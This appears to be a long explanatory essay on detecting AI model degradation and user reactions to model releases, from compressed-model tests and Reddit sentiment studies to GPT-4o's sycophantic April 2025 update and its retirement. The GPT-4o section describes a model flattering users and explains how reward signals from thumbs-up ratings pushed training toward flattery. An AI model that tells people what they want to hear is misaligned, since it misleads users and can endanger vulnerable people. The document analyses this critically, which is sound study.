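Kübler and colleagues tried this on openly available models compressed to run more cheaply. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.79 points lower on about 25,000 questions. By the paired test, the chance of such a result without a real loss was about 1 in 60,000. They also detected a 0.3-point drop in a larger Llama model, but the evidence for it is weaker. Their main test gave a chance of about 1 in 40, and they tested 17 models or configurations, so one such result by luck would not be very surprising.

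They also found that changed answers alone don't show that a model has got worse. Rerunning a model or moving it to different hardware switched 1.3–2.8% of its answers between right and wrong, with gains and losses roughly balancing. One compressed model changed on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy, while another changed on 9.0% and got worse.

Comparing results question by question would not have been enough to catch the first Claude bug of 2025. Suppose misrouting raised the error rate by 10 percentage points on the 0.8% of requests it affected. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points. If 2% of results also changed between runs by chance, a developer would need about 125,000 questions for the drop to reach two standard errors. If the developer sent every question to the wrong servers, about 100 would be enough, assuming that 15 answers became wrong and 5 became right. Developers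 therefore have to test each type of server separately, which they can do only after recognising that the type of server might matter.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

Users began complaining that chatbots had secretly got worse soon after ChatGPT's release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. In one test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. Half of the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

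The June version of GPT-4 had stopped showing any steps. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it called nearly every number composite (not prime). Half the numbers on the list were prime, so its 51% accuracy was no better than guessing.

Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that the study showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. A model that no longer responds to "think step by step" may still be able to solve the problem if someone words the request differently. The study's figures partly support this. Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a much smaller fall. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version ignoring an instruction that had previously helped. The researchers also suggested that many of the changes came from a weaker tendency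 to follow instructions.

The criticism matters most to someone asking whether OpenAI's technology had become less capable. A company that had built a product around the March wording got wrong answers in June either way. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the update was incompatible with what that company had learned. To find out whether the model still had the ability, Chen, Zaharia and Zou could have tried many wordings on both versions. If any of them had brought the June version back to 84%, users would have needed new prompts; otherwise, OpenAI would have needed to repair the model.

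### Complaints about GPT-6 Astra

In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team found no single large cause for complaints about its coding agent, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). To investigate, engineers changed the feedback command so they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. They tested each type of hardware and each recent version of the program, and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. A bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected under 0.25% of sessions.

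People had also begun to use Codex in longer sessions, so the program more often had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary. Tests showed that Codex did worse each time this happened. Some users were therefore right that they were getting worse results, even though the model had not changed.

Complaints about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had a less complete explanation. Within days of its release, users were reporting poor quality. 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Tibo's announcement on 12 September that the team had fixed several faults. Some add-on instructions written for earlier models were activating too often or stopping Astra from checking its work. An optional experiment, which affected roughly 4,000–5,000 users, could make it stop early or answer old messages. Some misconfigured servers were also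 giving measurably worse results.

Three days later, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a post from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, described an update that had reduced the problem but not ended it. Some users believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker model, and Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the worst affected. The post suggested that a shortage of computing power might be the cause but gave no measurements. The remaining complaints could have come from OpenAI substituting a weaker model, a reseller swapping in a cheaper one without OpenAI's knowledge, another server fault, or early excitement wearing off.

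Users had one test of their own, a web page that asked Astra for random numbers. The numbers a model makes up tend to follow recognisable patterns, so 快科技 recommended the page as a way to identify which model was answering. The page could perhaps expose a substitute, if its makers had checked it against known models, but it could not detect when the right model was running on a faulty server.

OpenAI could have tested the suspicion that it was substituting weaker models by checking which model and server had handled each reported request and a random sample of other requests from the same days and countries. If the reported requests had gone to a weaker model no more often than the others, substitution would have been an unlikely cause of the complaints. Outsiders could have run a fixed set of a few thousand tasks every day from launch, through ordinary accounts in several countries, and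 applied the paired test to the results. A drop in only one country's accounts would have suggested that the cause was how requests from that country were handled. If scores had held steady everywhere while complaints kept rising, the next step would have been to examine users' tasks and expectations.

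## Public posts about AI models: what changes around a release

Anthropic and OpenAI could trace complaints to particular servers and settings because they had the logs. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the complaints and praise that people post. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used such posts to compare how people wrote about AI models before and after 35 releases. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities devoted to AI products, dating from October 2022 to December 2025.

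### Turning posts into percentages

The researchers first used gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's openly available language model, to identify which AI models each post mentioned, from a list of 189 models arranged by company, product line, version and size. It found mentions in about 363,000 posts. Of these mentions, 41.5% identified only a company, and 7.6% identified all four levels. One researcher checked 397 random posts by hand and found that gpt-oss-120b had picked out 83% of the mentions exactly, and had nearly always assigned those it found to the right company and version.

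The program then labelled posts that mentioned a single model as positive, neutral or negative. Its instructions were to choose "neutral" unless the writer explicitly praised or criticised the system. Three people labelled 150 posts as a check. The published accuracy rates imply these counts:

| Label | Majority of people | Program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 34 | 22 |
| Neutral | 82 | 65 | 61 |
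| Negative | 42 | 51 | 40 |

The program agreed with the majority on 123 posts (82%), but 12 of the 34 posts it labeled positive were not. It labeled neutral posts as positive or negative, so the overall split of 38% negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral probably overstates the share of Reddit posts that express an opinion. A constant error rate would not create a difference between two periods, but the rate could change if a release brings more jokes or announcements.

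To find themes, the researchers divided the posts into 365 batches. In each batch, the program summarised excerpts, grouped similar ones and wrote a yes-or-no question for each theme, such as whether the writer complains about being forced onto a newer model. Merging duplicates reduced 4,979 themes to 236. The program checked each post only against the themes from its own batch. If posts from before and after a release mostly fell into different batches, a theme could appear to start from zero only because the earlier batches hadn't produced it. Two of the largest rises after the release of Claude 4 started from zero, so they should be read with some caution.

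Finally, the researchers compared equal periods before and after each release. The periods depended on how often a company released models, from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 for xAI. For each label or theme,

change = share of posts after release − share before

The analysis included only posts that mentioned one company's models and no competitor's. The result for GPT-5 therefore describes posts about OpenAI's models in general, including older models, during the weeks studied.

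### Why posts about OpenAI became more negative

Over the whole period, posts about OpenAI and Google became more negative, while posts about Anthropic became more positive. The table shows the estimated change in percentage points. Each estimate uses the median slope between all pairs of weeks, so a few unusual weeks have little influence.

| Company | Start | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
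| OpenAI | November 2022 | −1.3 | −18.9 | +18.8 |
| Google | March 2023 | −1.0 | −11.3 | +14.6 |
| Anthropic | November 2023 | +12.2 | +1.3 | −14.0 |

Praise for OpenAI hardly declined, but criticism replaced neutral posts, perhaps partly because people had different things to write about. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT community. Among requests for help, questions about how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while reports that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. How-to questions are usually neutral and fault reports are usually negative, so the average post can become more negative as people stop needing basic instructions, even if they are as satisfied as before.

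Rising standards, which Chen and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena's voters, could also explain the trends for OpenAI and Google, but for Anthropic something else must have outweighed them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative in communities devoted to Claude, compared with 28.7% elsewhere, so admirers in those communities don't seem to explain Anthropic's different trend. That comparison pools the whole period, however, so it doesn't rule out a change in who was posting. Programmers who arrived for Claude Code may have been happier with Claude than the people who had used it for other things.

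### Good and bad receptions

Seventeen of the 35 releases coincided with a statistically significant change in sentiment. The table shows some of the clearest cases, along with GPT-4o, whose change was not significant.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Positive (points) | Negative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
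| Claude 4.5 | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

After GPT-5, more people complained about worse performance, missing features and a forced upgrade, and some campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Many of these complaints became less common after GPT-5.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, driven more by fading anger than by enthusiasm. Subtracting 4.3 from 10.3 does not give the damage that remained, because the "before" period for GPT-5.1 was a later set of weeks, and opinion may have shifted in between.

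Many of the complaints about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that attracted huge attention, came from people who couldn't get it to respond because its servers were overloaded. Others objected to its refusals on politically sensitive subjects. People also compared R1 with other models more often, and in many of those comparisons they praised its ability and low price.

Around GPT-4o's release, posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest change of any theme. This change did not show up in sentiment. OpenAI had demonstrated real-time voice and camera features that most users couldn't try yet, and users were asking where those features were more than they were criticising the model.

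### Why a change after a release may have another cause

A before-and-after difference includes the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The 55 days after Claude 4.1 included a fault that Anthropic confirmed and the start of new weekly usage limits. Anthropic had announced the limits about two weeks before the release, so anger about them appeared both before and after it. That anger also changed form, with complaints about pricing and limits halving from 12.2% to 6.1% of posts, while complaints about erratic behaviour and unmet expectations rose as people began running out of usage in the middle of their work. The 104 days after Google's Gemini 2.5 included a replacement version of the model, a developer conference and new restrictions on free use.

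The same posts can also count against one release and in favour of the next. The 2,695 posts that followed Claude 4.1 are the "before" group for Claude 4.5. Part of Claude 4.5's apparent success may therefore come from the comparison with an unusually bad two months.

Trends already under way turn out to matter less. Negative posts about OpenAI rose by about 0.117 points a week, and the midpoints of two neighbouring 46-day periods are 6.6 weeks apart. The trend alone would add

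0.117 × 6.6 ≈ 0.8 points

That is half of the 1.6-point rise around GPT-4o, but only a small part of the 10.3 points around GPT-5.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a new crowd can matter. Suppose the people behind the 119 earlier posts wrote another 119 afterwards with exactly the same mix of opinions. The other 2,134 posts would have to be

16.0 × 2,253 / 2,134 ≈ 16.9 points

more negative to produce the observed rise. That is quite possible if they came from newcomers facing error messages, so the figures don't show that anyone changed their mind about DeepSeek.

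Posts also influence each other and some people post repeatedly, so a thousand posts contain less information than a thousand separate opinions. If ten posts were worth only one independent opinion, the standard error of GPT-5's rise would be about 2.5 points, and the rise would still be four times its standard error. The 2.5-point fall in negative posts after GPT-4.1, which looks highly significant if every post is independent, could easily be chance.

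An interrupted time series uses more of the data than two averages. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, used one to study a Reddit community for people with AI companions around GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. In its usual form, the model for daily sentiment is

sentiment = a + b × day + c × after + d × days since release

where "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and "days since release" stays at 0 until the release. The term b captures the existing trend, c an immediate jump and d any change in the trend. A brief outcry would show up as a jump that then fades, whereas a simple difference blends the two. The method still can't separate the release from anything else that happened on the same day.

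Posts about a competitor could serve as a comparison group, much as the other frozen models did on Chatbot Arena, if opinions of the two companies would have moved together without the release. The comparison fails if disappointed ChatGPT users move to Gemini and start posting about it.

The GPT-5 release probably caused most of the reaction, and the evidence for this is fairly good even without a comparison group. The change was large, and the themes changed in much the same way when Rahimzadeh and colleagues used only about nine days on either side of the release. The people posting also gave the forced switch as their reason. But the release included the withdrawal of older models, so people were not reacting only to GPT-5's answers.

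### What people report when something fails

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of problems people mention in 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, gathered from 51 Reddit communities. They had a language model sort the reported risks into seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model's labels matched human labels 87% of the time on a test of 200 entries. Incorrect or unreliable answers made up 58.4% of reports, privacy 3.9%, and unexplained reasoning 1.2%.

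These shares don't measure how common or serious the problems are, partly because users can't report what they can't see. A user can spot a fake citation but can't tell that a company kept a conversation it had promised to delete. Li and colleagues make a similar point about harms that users rarely see. Compared with what was expected, Claude's users reported more outages and other security or stability problems, Gemini's users more privacy problems, and ChatGPT's users more safety problems. These differences could come from the products or from what people use them for.

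*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 705 failures that people encountered when running or adapting DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own machines and reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two researchers labelled each report independently, with almost perfect agreement. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures, but between successive versions, reports shifted from problems running the model towards problems getting it to behave correctly. Incorrect output rose from 20.8% of reports for Qwen to 40.1% for Qwen2.5, and from 14.0% for Llama 2 to 29.4% for Llama 3.

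Incorrect output made up a larger share of reports in the newer versions of both Qwen and Llama, but the number of such reports rose only for Qwen. The two Qwen versions had almost the same total number of reports (245 and 247), so reports of incorrect output doubled. For Llama, total reports fell by 68%. For every 100 reports about Llama 2, there were 32 about Llama 3, of which about 9 (29.4%) were about incorrect output, down from 14. The share rose only because reports of crashes fell faster than reports of incorrect output.

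Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of maturing software, since people can notice what a model writes only once it runs. But the study compared versions rather than following users, and the people who tried Qwen2.5 may have had different skills and plans from those who tried the original. Incorrect output also doesn't always mean the model is bad. Across all the reports, about 58% of these failures came from the user's software, hardware or settings, which a developer could address with better installation tools and clearer instructions.

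### A poll on whether Gemini got worse

Polls can reach people who never write posts, but their results depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked. In *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?*, Walker (2026) asked readers of the technology site Android Authority: "Do you feel that Google Gemini has gotten worse in recent months?" More than 1,200 people had voted by November 2026. According to Walker's follow-up, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (2026), over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% didn't use Gemini. Excluding non-users, just under 65% said yes.

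If these were 1,200 randomly chosen readers, the margin of error would be about three points. But they chose to vote, and people with a grievance have more reason to. If only 20% of readers thought Gemini had got worse but they were six times as likely to vote as everyone else, they would cast

(20 × 6) / (20 × 6 + 80) = 60%

of the votes. Collecting more votes in the same way would not fix this. Android Authority's *Reader survey says Gemini is far more popular* reports an earlier poll in which just under 40% of over 8,000 voters named Gemini as the assistant they used most. That result is compatible with the later one, because people can use Gemini most since it came with their phone and still think it has declined.

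The question also asked people to remember how good Gemini used to be, and nobody had recorded their opinions at the time. It had no "better" option, so "no" combined people who saw an improvement with people who saw no change. Walker interprets "not sure" as a sign of no noticeable change, but those voters may not have used Gemini enough to judge.

A few days before the poll opened, Google removed its newer models from free accounts and its Pro models from the cheapest paid plan, according to Walker's *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (2026). This gave some voters an obvious reason to say yes, and they could be right that their service had got worse even if no model had changed. The poll didn't record which plan voters had, so its results don't distinguish people who lost models from subscribers who kept the same ones. The results give Google a good reason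 to investigate, but they can't show whether Gemini's answers declined, when, or for whom.

### Who posts and what they have already read

Dai and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. People also tend to post about things that are new or provoke strong feelings. The 137,154 posts they studied came from 89,346 people, or about 1.5 posts each, so most posters can't be followed over time. Satisfied users with nothing new to say drop out of the data, as do dissatisfied users who quit without complaining.

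Because people choose what to post about, public posts can also reveal a use that is rare but matters a great deal to a few people. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or other social or emotional subjects. Yet Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment began rising in May 2024, and calculated that automatic monitoring could have detected the rise by that October.

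What people read affects what they post next. Someone who reads in a thread that a model has got worse may start looking for mistakes, and may blame the next one on an update when they would previously have blamed their own wording. When Claude 4.1 came out, one Reddit user advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic made it worse. The Gemini poll appeared below an article in which the author described their frustrations and quoted several Reddit complaints. Its result then became a news story about Gemini's decline, which could prompt more people to complain.

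None of these studies measures how much of a surge comes from imitation. Some also favour widely seen posts. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, and Lee and colleagues combined the highest-scoring posts with the newest. To reduce the effect of imitation, researchers could count each person once and give more weight to complaints written before a fault became widely known. They could also look for details that a reader couldn't have copied, such as saved answers to the same request from before and after the suspected change.

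## GPT-4o: a flattering update and a disputed removal

Public complaints led OpenAI to reverse two decisions about GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025, users objected that an update had made the model flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users after protests. Despite further protests in early 2026, OpenAI retired the model. The April complaints exposed a clear fault, but it is harder to say how OpenAI should have interpreted the later ones, which came from people who wanted to keep a model with known safety problems.

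### An update that scored well in tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o. Engineers tested many small training changes separately and combined the promising ones into a single model. Before release, they ran that model on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff try it, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. In that test they looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people used the product.

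*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that one candidate for the April update, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the team had only its impressions to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI relied on those results and released HH.

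OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

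### How useful signals can add up to flattery

When OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models, it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and decides how much weight to give each. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone liked an answer because it solved their problem or because it praised them.

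OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer. The main signal scores the honest answer 2 points higher. The thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 4 points higher, and so does another new signal. If OpenAI adds only one of the new signals and gives it 20% of the weight, the honest answer's lead is

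0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points

and training still favours honesty. If OpenAI adds both, the main signal keeps only 60% of the weight, and the lead becomes

0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4 points

With both changes combined, the flattering answer scores higher, although the honest answer scored higher when engineers tested either change alone. Training repeats such comparisons many times, so even a small difference in score can noticeably change how the model behaves.

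OpenAI published this explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff mainly blamed the weight given to conversations users had liked.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and get more thumbs-up in the test. Daily visits aren't reliable evidence either, since people may come back for the flattery. OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on whether users were pleased. For example, it could have given the model plans with known flaws and counted how often the model pointed them out. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

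### What short-term feedback leaves out

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A thumbs-up, like an annotator's immediate judgment, comes too early to show whether a compliment that pleases someone on the first day will irritate them by the tenth. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

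OpenAI later said that people had also begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. The same degree of flattery can do more harm as people bring more serious questions. Flattery that is a nuisance in feedback on a poem could be dangerous when someone has decided to stop taking medication. A test built around older requests may miss this.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate rating, but it has a similar weakness. Someone who depends on constant approval may return every day and report being satisfied for months. OpenAI would also need to know how such people are doing in the rest of their lives, particularly since a month-long study it ran with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users.

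The outcry doesn't prove that most users disliked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users, and the A/B test suggests that many other people were happy with HH. OpenAI was still right to withdraw it. The number of people complaining mattered little, because anyone could check the fault they had found by typing in a bad idea.

### Removal, return and retirement

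On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model and most users lost access to GPT-4o. Reddit posts about OpenAI's models became more negative, and users filled a question-and-answer session there with requests to bring GPT-4o back. Within days, OpenAI restored it as an option for paying subscribers. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch usage when deciding how long to keep older models.

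Subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that conversations about sensitive or emotional subjects could switch to another model, whatever the user had chosen (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). OpenAI also tried to make the newer models more appealing. GPT-5.1, released in November, offered more choices of tone, including "Friendly" and "Quirky" (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025).

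On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement gave subscribers 15 days to prepare, although TechBriefly (2026) reported that Altman had earlier promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement.

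OpenAI removed GPT-4o in stages. The ChatGPT dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The dates for the API, which lets developers connect their own software to a model, come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a later OpenAI schedule and 量子位.

| Date | What OpenAI withdrew |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version that matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o |
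| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o in organisations' custom chatbots |
| 23 October 2026 | The original May 2024 version in the API |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | The last two dated text versions in the API |

OpenAI gave more notice for later retirements in ChatGPT. Its release notes show 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, another older model.

### How many people is 0.1%?

Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, who numbered about 800 million by late 2025, the figure would be about 800,000. Either number is much larger than the 23,930 signatures that the main petition to keep GPT-4o had gathered by October 2026, so most people who used the model did not sign it.

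The 0.1% figure is also a share of all users, including those who couldn't choose GPT-4o. As a second petition objected, free users couldn't select it, and ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to switch back each time. If 5% of users had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. A daily figure also leaves out many people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

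Even 2% is a small minority, and people who cared strongly about the model had good reason to change the setting. OpenAI was probably right that most subscribers had moved on, but some may have done so reluctantly after OpenAI repeatedly switched their conversations from the model they had selected to another one. Altman had said that usage would help decide the model's future, but OpenAI's default and switching rules affected that usage. OpenAI could have shown how strong the preference was by publishing the share of eligible subscribers who chose GPT-4o at least once a month, from its return in August until its retirement.

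### What people wrote under #keep4o

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X that included the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% showed attachment to the model, such as grief for a lost friend. About 13% described depending on it for work; one person had used it as a creative partner in their business. Both figures include the 6.3% of posts that expressed both attachment and dependence.

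Most of the posts fit none of the study's ten categories. Of the 611 that fit at least one, 66% showed attachment and 31% showed dependence for work. These percentages don't measure what share of the protesters felt attached, because all the posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, and the most attached people may have posted most often.

Lai also argues that taking away people's choice helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. Among posts with strong words such as "forced", 52% also made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned lost choice only indirectly or not at all, but only 31 posts used such strong words. Posts that complained about losing a choice in plainer terms were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. People who already saw the matter as one of rights may have preferred words like "forced".

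Wu's later study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a language model, classified 22,879 of the posts as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The table shows how common each main reason was among these posts. Each post could have up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
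|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

Among posts with a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% asked for continued access to GPT-4o. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, so the protest did not simply fade after the first shock. However, it may have depended on a fairly small group of people, since the average account posted about ten times.

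Wu's percentages are approximate. One person relabelled 200 posts, and their agreement with the majority label from five language models ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons. Wu had not yet checked the labels for demands this way.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts and comments from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences, but the samples are small, and the people who post about AI in each language may differ in other ways. The two estimates for English, 27% and 38%, differ enough to show that the result depends on how researchers find posts and define attachment. All three studies started with people who were already discussing GPT-4o, so none can show how many ordinary users shared their views.

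### Had later models become less empathetic?

Many protesters described the newer models as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim by giving the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 ten-message conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness, panic attacks and self-harm, and ran each one five times per model. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table shows the average scores for three of them.

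| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-4o, calculated from the published averages and spread, is 0.10 points, with a margin of error of about 0.23, so a large fall in empathy on this scale is unlikely. The changes in crisis recognition and safety are clearer. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse when someone with panic attacks asked for advice, scoring 7.64 for safety against GPT-4o's 9.68.

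These results don't show that users imagined the difference. The first author's company makes the automated judge, and no people rated the replies. The judge measured whether a reply recognised and reflected someone's feelings, which a model can do in a stiff or a friendly way. Typical scores were around 9 out of 10, which left little room to distinguish a good reply from one a user would treasure. The scripted messages stayed the same whatever the model wrote, so the test leaves out jokes, shared references and everything else that builds up over months of conversation.

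The study may not have compared the right models either. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the main GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. Keeman and Keeman used the older model through the API and list it only as GPT-4o. Wu points out that the newest dated version in the API was from November 2024, so they may have tested a model without the personality updates of 2025. A fairer test would have had GPT-4o's regular users talk to the version they knew from ChatGPT and to GPT-5.2, without knowing which was which, and rate how warm each one was. OpenAI could still run this test if it has kept a copy of that version.

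Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's less consistent replies were occasionally very warm, and that people remembered those moments better than its failures. That is possible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and it inspired no comparable campaign. They reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation, a claim that can't be tested with their data.

### How much weight should a committed minority get?

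GPT-4o's defenders may have found real value that OpenAI's release tests missed. The best evidence is that some of them described specific work they could no longer do as well. People who have spent months learning a model's habits can do worse after an update that improves its average performance, as the players in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did. OpenAI also used the complaints to change the tone of later models for everyone, which supports this view. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, which suggests that the wish for a warmer chatbot extended beyond the people posting complaints. But the same message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5%, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to restore the warmth whether or not it was good for people.

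The other possibility is that a small group had formed an attachment that OpenAI should not simply have satisfied. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters looking for such cases can't establish how common they are or whether the model caused them, and there is no evidence that these people supported the campaign. But the cases are serious enough to justify caution about a model that validates too much, and the crisis scores in Keeman and Keeman's study also support caution. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is close to the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o each day, but OpenAI made the estimate after GPT-5's release and did not say that the two groups were the same people.

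VentureBeat reports a stronger claim, that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem because users resisted GPT-4o's retirement only after it had catered to them so well. But people also campaign to save libraries and train lines that do them good, so devotion alone can't show whether a product is harmful or valuable. OpenAI would also need evidence about users' lives, such as whether they slept, worked and saw friends as much as before.

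The evidence doesn't settle which view is right for the group as a whole, and both may be true of the same person. Someone can rely on a chatbot to organise their day and also be too attached to it. OpenAI shouldn't ignore the group because it is small, since averages hide severe losses. If 999 of 1,000 users gain 1 point of satisfaction from a new model and one loses 100, the average still rises by 0.9 points, and the model would look like a success in an A/B test. OpenAI should find out about such a loss before deciding, but it doesn't have to prevent it in every case. People who lose a way of working need a better replacement or more time. People distressed at losing a companion need a gentler ending, and perhaps help, but their distress isn't a reason to keep a model that misses signs of self-harm.

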